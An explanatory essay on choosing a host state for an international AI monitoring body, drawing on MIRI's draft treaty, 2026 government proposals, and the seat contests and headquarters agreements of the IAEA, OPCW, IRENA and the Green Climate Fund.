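# Where to seat an international AI monitoring body: host-state agreements and immunities

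## What would an AI monitoring body do, and why does it matter where it sits?

An international AI monitoring body would check whether states and companies keep to agreed limits on advanced artificial intelligence. No such body exists yet. The obvious models are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Most of the evidence on how an AI body would fare in a given city comes from organisations like these, and applying it to AI is an inference.

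Every such organisation has a seat, the place of its legal headquarters, and a host state, the country where the seat lies. The host's police patrol the street outside, its consulates issue staff visas, its courts receive lawsuits, and local firms supply electricity and network connections. An organisation without its own territory depends on all of this. That dependence is awkward for an inspectorate that would hold the secrets of rival powers and valuable companies. To let such organisations do their work, states grant them privileges and immunities, which are exemptions from a state's taxes, controls, courts and police.

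### The work, as one draft treaty has it

How much protection the body needs depends on what it would do. One of the most detailed proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers think that superintelligent AI, if built with present methods, will probably cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty in fifteen articles. They concede that the political will for it does not exist. But a much milder agreement would need many of the same institutions and procedures, so the draft is useful even to readers who reject its aim.

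The highest body is an Executive Council, which decides by consensus and initially has two members, the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes these two as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the whole council. The Coalition Technical Body, one level below, is the actual monitoring body. Its Director-General serves a four-year term, renewable once, and the council can recall them at any time. The permanent staff of such an organisation, including inspectors, form its secretariat.

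The secretariat's work would start with counting chips. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised processors, which are expensive, hard to make and, in large numbers, hard to hide. Each state would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors (about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025) and move it into a facility that the state has declared to the Technical Body. The state would hand over a register listing the chips' location, type and quantity, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Before moving any chips, it would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval.

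There is some arithmetic behind the figure of 16. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and monitor runs above 10^22. At a realistic pace, sixteen H100s perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would need about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the ban. Someone with a smaller, unregistered cluster could still cheat, but only very slowly.

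Because the location of chips does not show what they are computing, the draft provides for continuous checks at the data centres. It offers a choice of methods, including inspectors in person, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power draw and network traffic, and reruns of declared computations to see whether the declarations were true. Military and other sensitive sites might get more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. Before any training run between the two thresholds, the state would have to report all the code and data to the Technical Body. The run could begin only after on-site inspectors representing the United States and China had approved it in writing. Those inspectors could not take storage devices or data away.

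The Technical Body could also demand copies of a model during and after training, and its officials would test models either at the monitored site or at the body's own facilities. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, so anyone who copies the file has the model. The body's servers could therefore hold the models themselves, whereas a nuclear inspectorate's files mostly describe dangerous material.

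The last part of the work is investigation. Whistleblowers could report hidden chips or secret training through confidential channels, and any member could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. If both council members agreed, the inspected state would have 24 hours to let the team in. No state would have to accept more than 20 such visits a year, and both the inspected state and the requesting state would have to approve the team's members.

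The fifteen articles drafted by Scher and colleagues do not name a headquarters or a way of choosing one, and they do not grant the organisation, its staff or its files any immunity. The nearest provisions are the approved lists of inspectors and some general duties to keep information confidential. This is a gap because the draft's challenge inspections are taken from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which does contain rules on immunity. Immunity for the organisation's own staff would also not automatically cover the people who would approve training runs, because they represent the United States and China.

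A second version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on the same danger. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all member states, a technical secretariat, and a 15-seat council that can approve a challenge inspection by majority vote. Its article on institutions does not say where the agency would be based either. The drafters admit that they are not well versed in international law, which may fully explain the omission. Lawyers usually settle such matters late, but here the choice of host could affect whether states are willing to hand over the data at all.

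### The September 2026 call, and Singapore's smaller steps

Governments have been vaguer than MIRI about what a monitoring body would do, and have said just as little about where it would sit. On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who get enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI models cross capability thresholds.

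The wording is cautious. Exploring an institution does not commit anyone to founding it, and an institution could "enable" verification by setting methods for national inspectors without employing any inspectors itself. An office that writes standards needs far less legal protection than one that holds chip registers and copies of models.

The published list has 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. They include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, South Africa, Kenya, Kazakhstan and Singapore, and ministers from Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were missing. (The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement of his own.) The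 United States and China, whose data centres matter most to any inspectorate, have therefore not endorsed even exploring the idea. The Netherlands, home to The Hague, is on the list, but Switzerland (Geneva) and Austria (Vienna) are not, although Austria is bidding for a UN AI centre.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, signed the call and then argued for starting small. He proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, so that others could learn from one company's or country's failures. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that he made the proposal on 28 October, at a virtual leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland. He urged countries to begin with a "practical and flexible approach", according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting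 pilot* (2026). Lee's *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026) reports that a junior colleague had already listed evaluation, incident reporting and communication as areas of common ground.

Singapore also supports a larger body. In September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports his view that it is too late to ask for a pause but that institutions able to set safeguards and standards would help. On 12 October Wong called for an independent global watchdog that could audit AI systems and tighten its requirements over time, as *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies* (Zaidi, 2026) reported. The government is also considering an invitation to join the AI organisation that China has proposed.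 Singapore seems to want to begin with what willing countries can do now and build towards the institution. Scher and colleagues propose a similar sequence, in which joint declarations, secure hotlines and trial inspections come before the formal agreement at stage four of six.

Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, propose an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that a coalition of willing states, scientific institutions and companies could start without a universal treaty. They would not let the United States and China delay it. This is probably the fastest way to get an office and staff, but it also gives the office the least legal protection at the start and makes it depend most on its host country.

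### Four layers of law

The main ideas in this branch of law are immunity, inviolability and waiver. Immunity protects its holder from a court's power to judge, but it does not make an unlawful act lawful. Most staff have only functional immunity, which covers what they do in their official role. A company could not sue an inspector over a finding, but someone injured by the inspector's careless driving off duty could go to court. Inviolability forbids the authorities to enter, search, seize or detain. It can apply to a building, a person or the organisation's archives, meaning all its documents and records, on paper or in electronic form. Waiver is the organisation's decision to give up an immunity in a particular case, for example so that a court can try an inspector who took a bribe. The organisation decides because the immunity exists for its benefit, not the inspector's.

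States put these protections into law in four layers, and each layer binds a different set of states.

The first source of privileges and immunities is the founding treaty, which binds every state that joins but tends to cover them only briefly. The IAEA's Statute, for example, grants the agency, in each member's territory, the privileges and immunities its functions require, and leaves the details to separate agreements. The treaty does not bind states that never join. This is the most important limit for an AI body, because if the United States or China stayed out, the treaty would give inspectors no rights at the data centres there.

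The headquarters agreement, a treaty between the organisation and its host, comes next. It normally contains the detailed rules on who may enter the building, what the host may tax, how quickly it must issue visas and what its police must guard. It binds no state other than the host, so the Austrian agreement stops protecting an inspector who flies from Vienna to another country.

To secure immunities outside the host state, organisations use a wider agreement open to all their members. The United Nations has had one since 1946 and the IAEA since 1959. The agreement binds a member only if its government accepts it separately from joining the organisation, and some governments attach reservations. The OPCW has instead negotiated agreements with individual members. Under both approaches, protection varies from one country to the next.

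The fourth layer consists of each state's own statutes, which bind that state's courts, police and customs officers. These can matter more than the treaties, at least when a problem first arises. In the United Kingdom, judges enforce a treaty of this kind only so far as Parliament has written it into law. In the United States, a 1945 act lets the president decide by executive order which organisations enjoy immunity, and later withdraw it. A state that breaks a treaty by following its own statute is still in breach, but that is little immediate help to an inspector whom the police have detained.

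### One report, from data centre to headquarters

A monitoring body needs protection from its host, the inspected state, and other powers that want its secrets or dislike its findings. Each has different opportunities to interfere, and following a single report shows where they arise. Suppose the body has its seat in Vienna and is sending an inspector to a data centre in Texas to check whether the chips there have been used for an undeclared training run.

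The inspected state can obstruct an inspection before the inspectors travel. States usually insist on designation, the right to accept or refuse inspectors by name, and the two-sided approval of teams in the MIRI draft is a version of it. A government that resented an inspector's last report could reject that inspector, and no immunity would help. It could also delay the visa. Customs officers could ask to open the inspector's laptop at the airport, the data centre's owner could invoke trade secrets, and in a bad case the police could arrest the inspector for espionage. The agreement with Austria has no bearing on any of this. The inspector's protection depends on whether the United States has joined the founding treaty, whether it has accepted a wider agreement on immunities, and what its own statutes require of the officials the inspector meets.

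The inspector's report might contain serial numbers, power readings and a judgement that the readings do not fit the declared work. It is now part of the body's archives, and every state that has accepted their inviolability must leave it alone, wherever it is. But the report crosses the Atlantic through cables that several intelligence services would like to read, and this is where other powers can most easily intercept it. The agreements do not bind states that have not joined them, and even a state that has joined can copy the report without leaving a trace, so good encryption will probably protect it better than any treaty.

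The host's opportunities begin in Vienna. Under a normal headquarters agreement, Austrian police may not enter the building without consent, and an Austrian court may not order the body to hand over the report. If the data centre's owner sued for damages, the court would have to dismiss the case unless the body waived its immunity. Austria could still delay the visa of the analyst who is to check the readings, or overlook a foreign intelligence service working across the street. The other two parties also get a second chance here, because the US government, or any other with influence in Vienna, can ask Austria to do things that it could not do itself.

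Finally, the report goes to the member states, and the two MIRI-linked drafts differ on this step. Under the treaty on the book's website, the agency would keep information about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the Technical Body would pass everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, to the United States and China to support their own verification. The report's secrecy would then depend on those two governments, wherever the body has its headquarters.

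## How have international organisations chosen their seats?

International law does not fix where an organisation must sit or how its founders should decide, so each group of founding states makes its own arrangements. Governments that want to host start campaigning long before a treaty exists. Even so, the same steps recur often enough to count as a usual procedure. Their order matters because a country tends to promise most while it is still competing to host.

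### From first offer to treaty text

A would-be host usually starts the process by making an offer, as China did when it proposed Shanghai for its own AI organisation. Austria proposed Vienna for the OPCW in February 1990, according to the UN's *Letter dated 90/02/12 from the Permanent Representative of Austria* (1990). The Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum negotiating the chemical weapons ban, finished the text two and a half years later. Sometimes the founders ask for bids instead. In December 2011 the UN climate conference in Durban invited countries to host the new Green Climate Fund, which would pay for climate projects in developing countries, and six applied.

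The founders then need a way to compare the candidates. The Durban conference asked bidders what privileges and immunities they could give the fund and its officials, and what financial and administrative support they could offer. The negotiators for the OPCW used a questionnaire, which Switzerland answered on Geneva's behalf on 10 April 1992. The Swiss reply is in *Organisation de contrôle des armes chimiques*, a file in Dodis, a database of Swiss diplomatic documents.

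Meanwhile, the candidates lobby governments and host site visits. The Dutch ambassador in London delivered a memorandum on The Hague's candidacy to the Foreign Office in November 1991, and Austria's foreign minister delivered one on Vienna's the following February, according to a minister's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1992). When the United Nations was choosing its seat after the Second World War, Philadelphia treated visiting delegates to an orchestral concert, lunch in the art museum and a helicopter trip to meet a farmer, according to TIME. Backers of the Black Hills of South Dakota argued that their region, unlike the coastal cities, was out of reach of an atomic bomb.

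Founders generally prefer to choose a seat without a contested vote, because the states that lose will still be paying members of the organisation. They consult each other informally or hold non-binding straw polls, so that weak candidates can withdraw before a public defeat. If several strong candidates remain, the founders hold a formal ballot.

Founders can name the seat in the founding treaty, as in *Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which places the OPCW in The Hague. Moving the OPCW would therefore mean changing the treaty. Other founders leave the choice to the organisation's first conference. Either way, they usually set up a preparatory commission, a temporary body of signatory states that hires the first staff and negotiates the headquarters agreement. The IAEA's list of documents for its first conference includes separate recommendations from this commission on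 the permanent seat and on the facilities there.

### Vienna, 1956–57

Vienna, Geneva, Copenhagen and Rio de Janeiro all wanted to host the IAEA. Fischer, in a history of the agency, attributes Austria's eagerness to its recent past. Germany had annexed the country in 1938, and the four-power occupation after the war had ended only in 1955. Heinz Haymerle, a senior official in the Austrian foreign ministry, later explained over lunch that nobody except Mexico had noticed when Austria disappeared from the map, and that somebody would notice next time if Vienna had an international organisation. A host that believes an organisation makes it safer has its own reason to treat that organisation well.

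The United States did not support Austria at first. In March 1956 Willard Libby, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's nuclear programme, wanted the headquarters in New York City, according to the commission's *Agenda Planning Session* (1956). The commission then asked the State Department to press for a site in the United States. Its minutes also record Geneva as the staff's second choice.

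Elbrick (1956), in *Austrian Interest in Selection of Vienna as Permanent Site for IAEA*, told a superior in the State Department that Vienna was far in the lead to host the agency. The Austrians had been canvassing UN members since March and had won over the Soviet bloc, India and many Western European countries, while the Latin Americans were waiting to see what the United States would do. Geneva was the only other city mentioned favourably, and the Soviet Union seemed ready to accept it too. Geneva had better technical facilities, but Elbrick warned that American opposition to Vienna would do political damage and probably fail.

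The US State Department memo also set out the arguments that Austria's ambassador, Karl Gruber, was about to make. Austria, unlike Switzerland, was a member of the UN. Vienna was cheap, and the government would do all it could to provide facilities. Austria was militarily neutral but Western in spirit, and the United States had already put more than a billion dollars into it since the war. There was also a tactical reason to agree to Vienna, since Washington could then save its disagreements with the Soviets and Indians for more troublesome questions. Elbrick recommended that the department acknowledge the force of many of these points and take them to the secretary of state, without making a firm promise.

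Fischer stresses that Vienna lay on the frontier between the Western and Soviet spheres, which made it acceptable to both sides. The founders also expected the agency to store large amounts of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb, which was another reason to choose a neutral country. An AI monitoring body that kept copies of advanced models would raise a similar worry, but its location would protect them less because a thief can copy a model from another continent.

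The conference that approved the IAEA's Statute in October 1956 also passed a resolution in favour of Vienna. The choice was not yet formally settled, because a preparatory commission of 18 states still had to make a recommendation and the agency's first General Conference had to approve it. But the commission moved to Vienna before that approval, in July and August 1957, under temporary immunities that Austria had granted in the IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of Austria and the Preparatory Commission* (1957). The General Conference also met in Vienna, where it approved the choice that October.

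By then the commission had little left to bargain with. Eleven days before the conference opened, its executive secretary, Paul Jolles, reported on talks with the Austrians, according to the IAEA Preparatory Commission's *Provisional Summary Record of the Sixty-First Meeting* (1957). One of the proposed buildings, the Spital der Kaufmannschaft, was hard to reach, and the Austrians were looking into a special rush-hour bus. They also planned a large conference hall in the Hofburg, the former imperial palace, but it would have no gallery for press or public and would not be ready for the following year's session. Negotiators had still not finished the headquarters agreement. The IAEA's *Headquarters Agreement* (1957) records that the conference approved the text on 23 October, and the University of Vienna's *The Creation of the IAEA* dates the signing to 11 December.

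The IAEA's temporary headquarters was the old Grand Hotel beside the opera house, where by its own account it stayed until August 1979. In 1967, a decade after the decision on the IAEA's seat, Austria offered a 160,000-square-metre site by the Danube for the agency and the UN's industrial development organisation, UNIDO, which was also setting up in Vienna. The IAEA's *The Agency's Permanent Headquarters in the Donaupark* describes the site. Minutes of a UNIDO board meeting record thanks for Austria's offer to build UNIDO's headquarters at Austria's own expense.

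The top posts involved a separate bargain. Many delegations had understood that the first director general would be a scientist from a neutral country, and they had a Swede in mind. The United States wanted Sterling Cole, a Republican congressman. In August 1957 Washington accepted Soviet terms for Cole's appointment, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *International Atomic Agency*. Fischer thinks these terms included the chairmanship of the first board, which went to an ambassador from Czechoslovakia, a Soviet ally. A government that gives way on the choice of city can seek senior posts in return.

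Vienna's record as a host soon led to another request. The New Zealand Press Association's *A-Test Ban Body* reported that in July 1959 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain jointly asked Austria whether a future organisation for the control of nuclear tests could have its headquarters there, and that Austria agreed. The three powers never set up the organisation, but their request shows a shorter way to choose a seat, in which rivals agree on a host among themselves and then approach it, without bidding.

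### The Hague, 1992

The Hague, Geneva and Vienna competed to host the OPCW (Diplomat Magazine, 2017). Austria and Switzerland were neutral, while the Netherlands belonged to NATO. Austrian officials said that Vienna would be the most impartial site, closer to the East than Switzerland and outside NATO, according to *Anti-Chemical-Weapons Group Seeking a Home* (The Christian Science Monitor, May 1992). They offered to pay for a new headquarters, contribute to a laboratory and provide temporary quarters, and they flew the negotiators to Vienna. The Swiss pointed to their neutrality and to the other organisations in Geneva, where the negotiators were already working. The Dutch said their country was one of the least expensive in Europe and promised a new building called the Peace Tower.

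The Hague won the seat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The Dutch terms survive in unusual detail because the treaty's signatories attached them to the resolution that set up the OPCW's preparatory commission (Federation of American Scientists, *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission*). For up to five years, the commission would have 3,300 square metres of offices near the Peace Palace without paying rent, maintenance or energy bills. The OPCW itself could then have up to 18,000 square metres in the Peace Tower, free for the first three years and at a guaranteed rent of $250 per square metre after that. If that rent was annual, as it presumably was, three free years in the whole space would have been worth about $13.5 million at 1992 prices. The Dutch would also lend a conference room for about 170 delegations, free for up to eight years.

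The offer included help with inspections. A Dutch defence laboratory would give the organisation free access to its database of chemical measurements and train 100 to 150 candidate inspectors, mainly from developing countries, free of charge. It could also analyse samples and calibrate equipment at cost. The Dutch had already held a nine-day workshop for potential inspectors in June 1992 at Rijswijk, outside The Hague. The workshop appears among the papers in the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992). During the workshop, the committee's chairman issued a revised draft of the whole convention.

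The Netherlands may also have had a less visible advantage. It was a member of the Conference on Disarmament, while the same report lists Austria and Switzerland among the non-member states that took part in the talks at their own request. Because the conference works by consensus, the Dutch had a formal say over the text that would name the seat, and their two competitors did not. Such a say plainly helps a bidder, though nothing in the report shows that it made the difference here.

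Some of the free furniture and equipment depended on the OPCW buying its supplies, at normal prices, from a supplier chosen by The Hague. But the signatories had a written list of the host's promises, which the IAEA's founders lacked in September 1957. The Federation of American Scientists text requires the headquarters agreement to be based on that list. Even so, the location changed. The tower was to stand next to the central railway station, but the OPCW's actual headquarters is near the congress centre, in another part of the city.

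### Abu Dhabi, 2009, and Songdo, 2012

Two younger organisations chose seats outside Europe. One was the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), which advises governments on wind, solar and similar power. It chose Abu Dhabi, the capital of an oil exporter, over Bonn and Vienna. Bonn had looked like the natural seat because IRENA was largely a German initiative and held its founding conference there in January 2009.

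The United Arab Emirates argued that it was time a global organisation had its headquarters in the developing world. It also offered premises in the new low-carbon district of Masdar City, support for running costs, and $50 million a year in cheap loans for renewable energy projects in developing countries. The loans mattered because they benefited the states choosing the seat, whereas free offices benefit only the organisation.

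In June 2009, IRENA's preparatory commission met at Sharm el-Sheikh and settled the contest for its seat by dividing the organisation among three cities. It gave Abu Dhabi the headquarters, Bonn a centre for innovation and technology, and Vienna an office for liaison with other organisations. At the same meeting, a French official became interim director-general. This kind of split keeps the support of the losing candidates, but the organisation has to run more offices, each of which needs its own legal protection.

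The Green Climate Fund's contest was more formal. Germany (with Bonn), Switzerland (with Geneva), Poland, Mexico, Namibia and South Korea bid. The fund's board, with 12 members from developed countries and 12 from developing countries, made the decision. At a meeting in Songdo on 20 October 2012, the board voted to base the fund there, in a new business district built on reclaimed land near Seoul. The UN climate conference in Doha endorsed the result in December.

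To host the Green Climate Fund, South Korea offered free floors in a new tower, $1 million a year towards running costs and $40 million to help developing countries prepare projects. It could also appeal to both halves of the board, because it counted as a developing country under the climate convention but was rich enough to pay like a developed one. Bonn lost even though it hosted the convention's secretariat, which was helping to run the fund in the meantime. South Korea also promised immunities, but these could not protect the fund's staff in the other countries where they worked.

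### Neutral hosts and acceptable hosts

Neutrality explains at most part of the IAEA's choice of Vienna, although people often say that an organisation meant to watch over rival powers needs a neutral host. Austria's chancellor made that point to the agency's General Conference in 1958, saying that the country's international status suited the agency's work, according to the IAEA's record. Neutrality may explain why Copenhagen, in a NATO country, stood little chance. But Switzerland was neutral too, and the Soviets seemed willing to accept Geneva. Austria's UN membership, an energetic campaign and American hopes for Austria are more convincing reasons why Vienna beat Geneva.

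The OPCW fits the claim even less well, because its inspectors visit military sites and the Netherlands, a NATO member, beat two neutral countries to host it. The timing probably mattered, because governments worried less about a host's bloc than they had in 1956. The Soviet Union had dissolved in December 1991, and Washington and Moscow were cooperating on destroying their chemical weapons. The two neutral candidates may also have split the support of states that cared about neutrality. The treaty and the resolution record what the Dutch offered but not why other governments accepted it. Abu Dhabi and Songdo are also in countries with close military ties to the United States, but they are weaker counterexamples because the organisations they host, IRENA and the Green Climate Fund, don't inspect anyone.

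A more modest claim fits the two inspectorates better, namely that the host must be a place no indispensable member will refuse. Neutrality is one way to meet this condition. Several cities can meet it, and other factors then decide between them.

Money is one factor in the choice of a seat, but Austria offered the OPCW a new headquarters and still lost. The Dutch offer suited the organisation's needs better because it included trained inspectors and a working laboratory. The Emirati offer to host IRENA and the Korean offer to host the Green Climate Fund included money for the countries voting on the seat. An AI monitoring body would want secure computing, reliable power and engineers who can read a data centre's records, so a host could offer those.

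Regional balance is a more flexible argument, because it can be made for almost any city. In 1946 a delegate on the UN's headquarters committee rejected San Francisco because the Pacific's problems would dominate there, rejected Europe for a similar reason, and concluded that New York was the ideal centre. The argument helped the winning bidders in 2009 and 2012, when developing countries had many of the votes and the winners also had money. It did little for Rio de Janeiro in 1956, and both inspectorates went to Europe.

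Cities close to existing expertise have lost surprisingly often. The IAEA went to Vienna, although the University of Vienna's *Austria and the IAEA* describes Austria as on the margins of nuclear history and the State Department thought Geneva technically stronger. Geneva also lost the OPCW, though the negotiators were already there, and Bonn lost both later contests despite a head start. The main exception is the Dutch laboratory, which the Netherlands deliberately made part of its bid. Experts will move for a job, or work in a branch office like IRENA's in Bonn. This suggests that a city would not need a leading AI company to be a serious candidate, although AI specialists are now much better paid than the chemists of 1992 were and might be harder to move.

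The choice of seat would depend on who founds the body. The two-member council in the draft by Scher and colleagues would probably act much as the three powers did in 1959, with the United States and China agreeing on a city and then asking it to host. The coalition that Chesterman and Hall propose would have more voters and less money, as was the case when Abu Dhabi and Songdo won. It might quickly pick a generous host and discover years later that the United States or China would not send its secrets there.

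## What does a headquarters agreement promise, and where does it stop?

After a host wins the seat with an offer that is mostly about money and buildings, it negotiates a headquarters agreement that is mostly about control. Austria and the IAEA signed theirs in December 1957, and the IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the Republic of Austria* (1959) prints it in full. The member states of the OPCW (1997) approved an agreement with the Netherlands almost forty years later. The two texts share much of their wording, and both even give the host duties over snow removal from public streets. The drafters probably had reasons for the differences, several of which would matter to an AI monitoring body.

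### The building and the street outside

Austrian law applies inside the IAEA's headquarters, and Austrian courts can judge what happens there, except where the headquarters agreement provides otherwise. A theft in the canteen, for example, would count as a theft committed in Austria. This is so even though Austria recognises the headquarters' "extraterritoriality", a word that suggests foreign soil. The Dutch agreement does not use the word and simply makes the headquarters inviolable.

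Each host mainly gives up the right to enter the premises without permission. Austrian officials may enter on duty only with the Director General's consent, and nobody may serve court papers inside without it. The Dutch rule is similar, but adds that anyone who enters with permission must leave when asked. Police can still watch the entrances from the street, and neither organisation may shelter people who are avoiding arrest.

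Austria may apply reasonable fire and sanitary rules, but its agreement does not settle what firefighters should do if they cannot get the Director General's consent. The Dutch agreement presumes consent when there is no time to reach the Director-General or a representative. That is sensible for a chemical laboratory, but a body that stored copies of advanced models would want a stricter rule, because someone could otherwise use a fire alarm to get in.

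Both organisations can also make regulations for their own premises, and these override any conflicting host law. If the host objects, the regulation applies until arbitrators settle the dispute. This may be the most generous term in either agreement, since the organisation benefits from any delay. An AI body might use it to exempt its servers from a local data-retention law, if it needed the regulation to do its work.

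The agreements define the premises differently. In Vienna, the organisation and the government settle the boundaries in supplementary agreements. The IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf, for example, have their own agreement, which the IAEA lists as approved by its board in February 1982. The Dutch definition covers any building that the OPCW uses for its official work, whoever owns it, including laboratories and equipment stores. If an AI body rented a server hall at short notice, the Dutch wording would probably cover it at once, whereas the Austrian wording would require the government's agreement first.

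Outside the walls, the host must use "due diligence" to stop intruders and disturbances, and must post the police needed to do so. This requires a proper effort, so a successful break-in would not by itself put Austria in breach. The host decides how many officers to post in the street, but they may enter to keep order only if the Director General asks. Both hosts must also take reasonable steps to stop neighbours from using their land in ways that obstruct the organisation's work. A lawyer could argue that this covers a listening post across the road, although the drafters were more likely thinking of noise and building sites.

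Only the Austrian agreement has a general security clause. If Austria thinks its own security requires precautions that affect the agreement, it must approach the IAEA and agree on the measures with it. In return, the IAEA must cooperate to avoid harming Austria's security. The clause lets the host raise security concerns without acting alone. An AI body's host would certainly have such concerns, because a building full of other countries' most valuable models would attract spies and perhaps more serious threats.

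### Power, communications and imports

Austria must use its powers, as far as the Director General asks, to see that the headquarters gets electricity, water, gas, telephone and other services on fair terms. In a shortage, it must give the IAEA's needs the same importance as those of essential government agencies. The Netherlands makes much the same promise, but adds "any means of communication" to the list and bars anyone from digging under the headquarters without consulting the organisation.

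Neither host guarantees an uninterrupted electricity supply. The Dutch authorities need to act only within their competence, and neither government promises to build new power lines. The organisation gets the lowest government rate only where public authorities supply the service or control its price, so this protection may be worth little where private firms sell electricity at market rates. These terms are adequate for offices, but a monitoring body that tested large models on its own hardware could have a very large electricity bill and would need a specific promise of capacity. If the host rationed power unfairly, arbitrators could rule on it only long after the tests had stopped.

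The promises on communications are broader. Austria must keep the IAEA's official messages free from censorship and any form of interception, and must let it use codes, couriers and sealed bags. The Dutch agreement, written forty years later, makes official communications inviolable and also mentions software. The OPCW needs Dutch consent for a wireless transmitter, but the government may not unreasonably withhold it once the two have agreed on the wavelength. Both agreements also make the archives inviolable. Because interception can go unnoticed, a dispute over these clauses might never reach an arbitrator.

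Tax provisions take up a good deal of a headquarters agreement but give an inspectorate little to worry about. The IAEA is exempt from taxes, although Austria may refund indirect taxes in lump sums instead of waiving them, and may tax the landlord of any property the agency rents. The Netherlands lists its exemptions one by one, and relieves occasional purchases of value-added tax only on invoices above 500 guilders (about €227). Neither host taxes the salaries of international staff.

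The same articles also exempt the organisation from import and export restrictions, which an AI body would value more. Austria's exemption expressly includes scientific and industrial equipment, so the body could bring in chips for its test cluster and send out cameras for data centres without asking the host for a licence. But the exporting country's own controls would still apply, and the United States could refuse to let the chips leave. The Dutch clause covers only restrictions "imposed by the Government", and it is unclear whether this includes European Union export rules, which apply directly in the Netherlands. Founders would do well to settle this in the agreement.

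### Delegates, staff and visitors

Both hosts must admit delegates, staff and experts, even from countries with which they have no diplomatic relations. They must issue visas free of charge and as promptly as possible, roughly what the United States promised the United Nations in 1947, but neither host's agreement sets a deadline. The host may not refuse or expel people because of their official work for the organisation, but it can still cite other reasons, and the organisation would have trouble proving that a stated reason was a pretext. An arbitrator's ruling would usually come after the meeting the delegate wanted to attend.

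The Austrian list of protected visitors is longer than the Dutch one. It includes accredited journalists and anyone the IAEA invites on official business, provided the Director General gives the government their names before they arrive. Suppose an engineer came to headquarters to report a secret training run. An invitation would be enough to protect the engineer under the Austrian wording, but the host government would learn the engineer's name. Under the Dutch wording, the organisation would have to treat the engineer as an expert it was consulting.

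Expulsion is possible in both countries. Austria may expel the people on its list only if they abuse their right of residence. The foreign minister must approve each expulsion after consulting the Director General or, for a delegate, the delegate's government. The Director General can also appear in the proceedings on behalf of anyone except a delegate. People with diplomatic status are instead subject to diplomatic custom, which lets a host send them home without giving reasons. The Dutch agreement spells out similar safeguards only for experts and officials of other organisations, so the OPCW's own staff have less written protection from expulsion than the IAEA's.

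Staff of the IAEA and the OPCW have functional immunity, and those at senior professional grades receive the protections of diplomats. The OPCW's more junior staff get those of an embassy's administrative staff, so Dutch police may arrest them for crimes unconnected with their duties. The Dutch agreement excludes road accidents from immunity. It also gives inspectors on mission priority at customs and security checks, and the right to take equipment and samples in and out of the country. The IAEA's 1957 agreement with Austria has no specific provision for inspectors. An AI body should copy the Dutch provision on inspectors and add storage devices to it by name.

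A host's own citizens get less protection than other staff. The Netherlands guarantees functional immunity to Dutch employees of the OPCW. Austria promises its citizens at the IAEA only the immunities it accepts under international law, plus tax relief and some protection from military call-up. This would matter for an AI body that recruited many engineers locally, because their own government would be best placed to put pressure on them.

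### Waiver, arbitration and termination

The head of each organisation decides whether to waive an official's immunity. For the heads themselves, the IAEA's governing board and the OPCW's Executive Council decide. Both agreements require a waiver when immunity would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the organisation's interests. If the host thinks that someone is abusing an immunity, it can demand consultations and then go to arbitration, but the official keeps the immunity in the meantime.

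Arbitration is the final step for nearly every dispute about these agreements. The organisation and the host each choose one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. In the Austrian version, the president of the International Court of Justice picks the third if the first two cannot agree within six months. But the clause has no remedy if one side never appoints its own arbitrator, so either side could perhaps stall the case indefinitely. In the Dutch version, the court's president can also appoint that missing arbitrator after two months, and the panel decides by majority under established rules.

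Even the better clause is slow, and neither agreement provides for a ruling within days. Until there is a ruling, whichever side controls the disputed thing gets its way. The organisation controls its internal regulations, while the host controls visas, customs and the power supply. Founders of an AI body could ask for a standing arbitrator who can issue a temporary order within, say, 72 hours, which would probably help the inspectors more than additional text on immunity.

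Neither the OPCW's host nor the IAEA's can end its headquarters agreement by giving notice. The OPCW agreement ends only if both parties consent. The IAEA agreement ends if both parties consent or if the agency moves its permanent headquarters out of Austria, which only the agency can decide to do. Amendments also need both parties' consent. A later government that disliked the organisation could make its work difficult but could not lawfully force it to leave.

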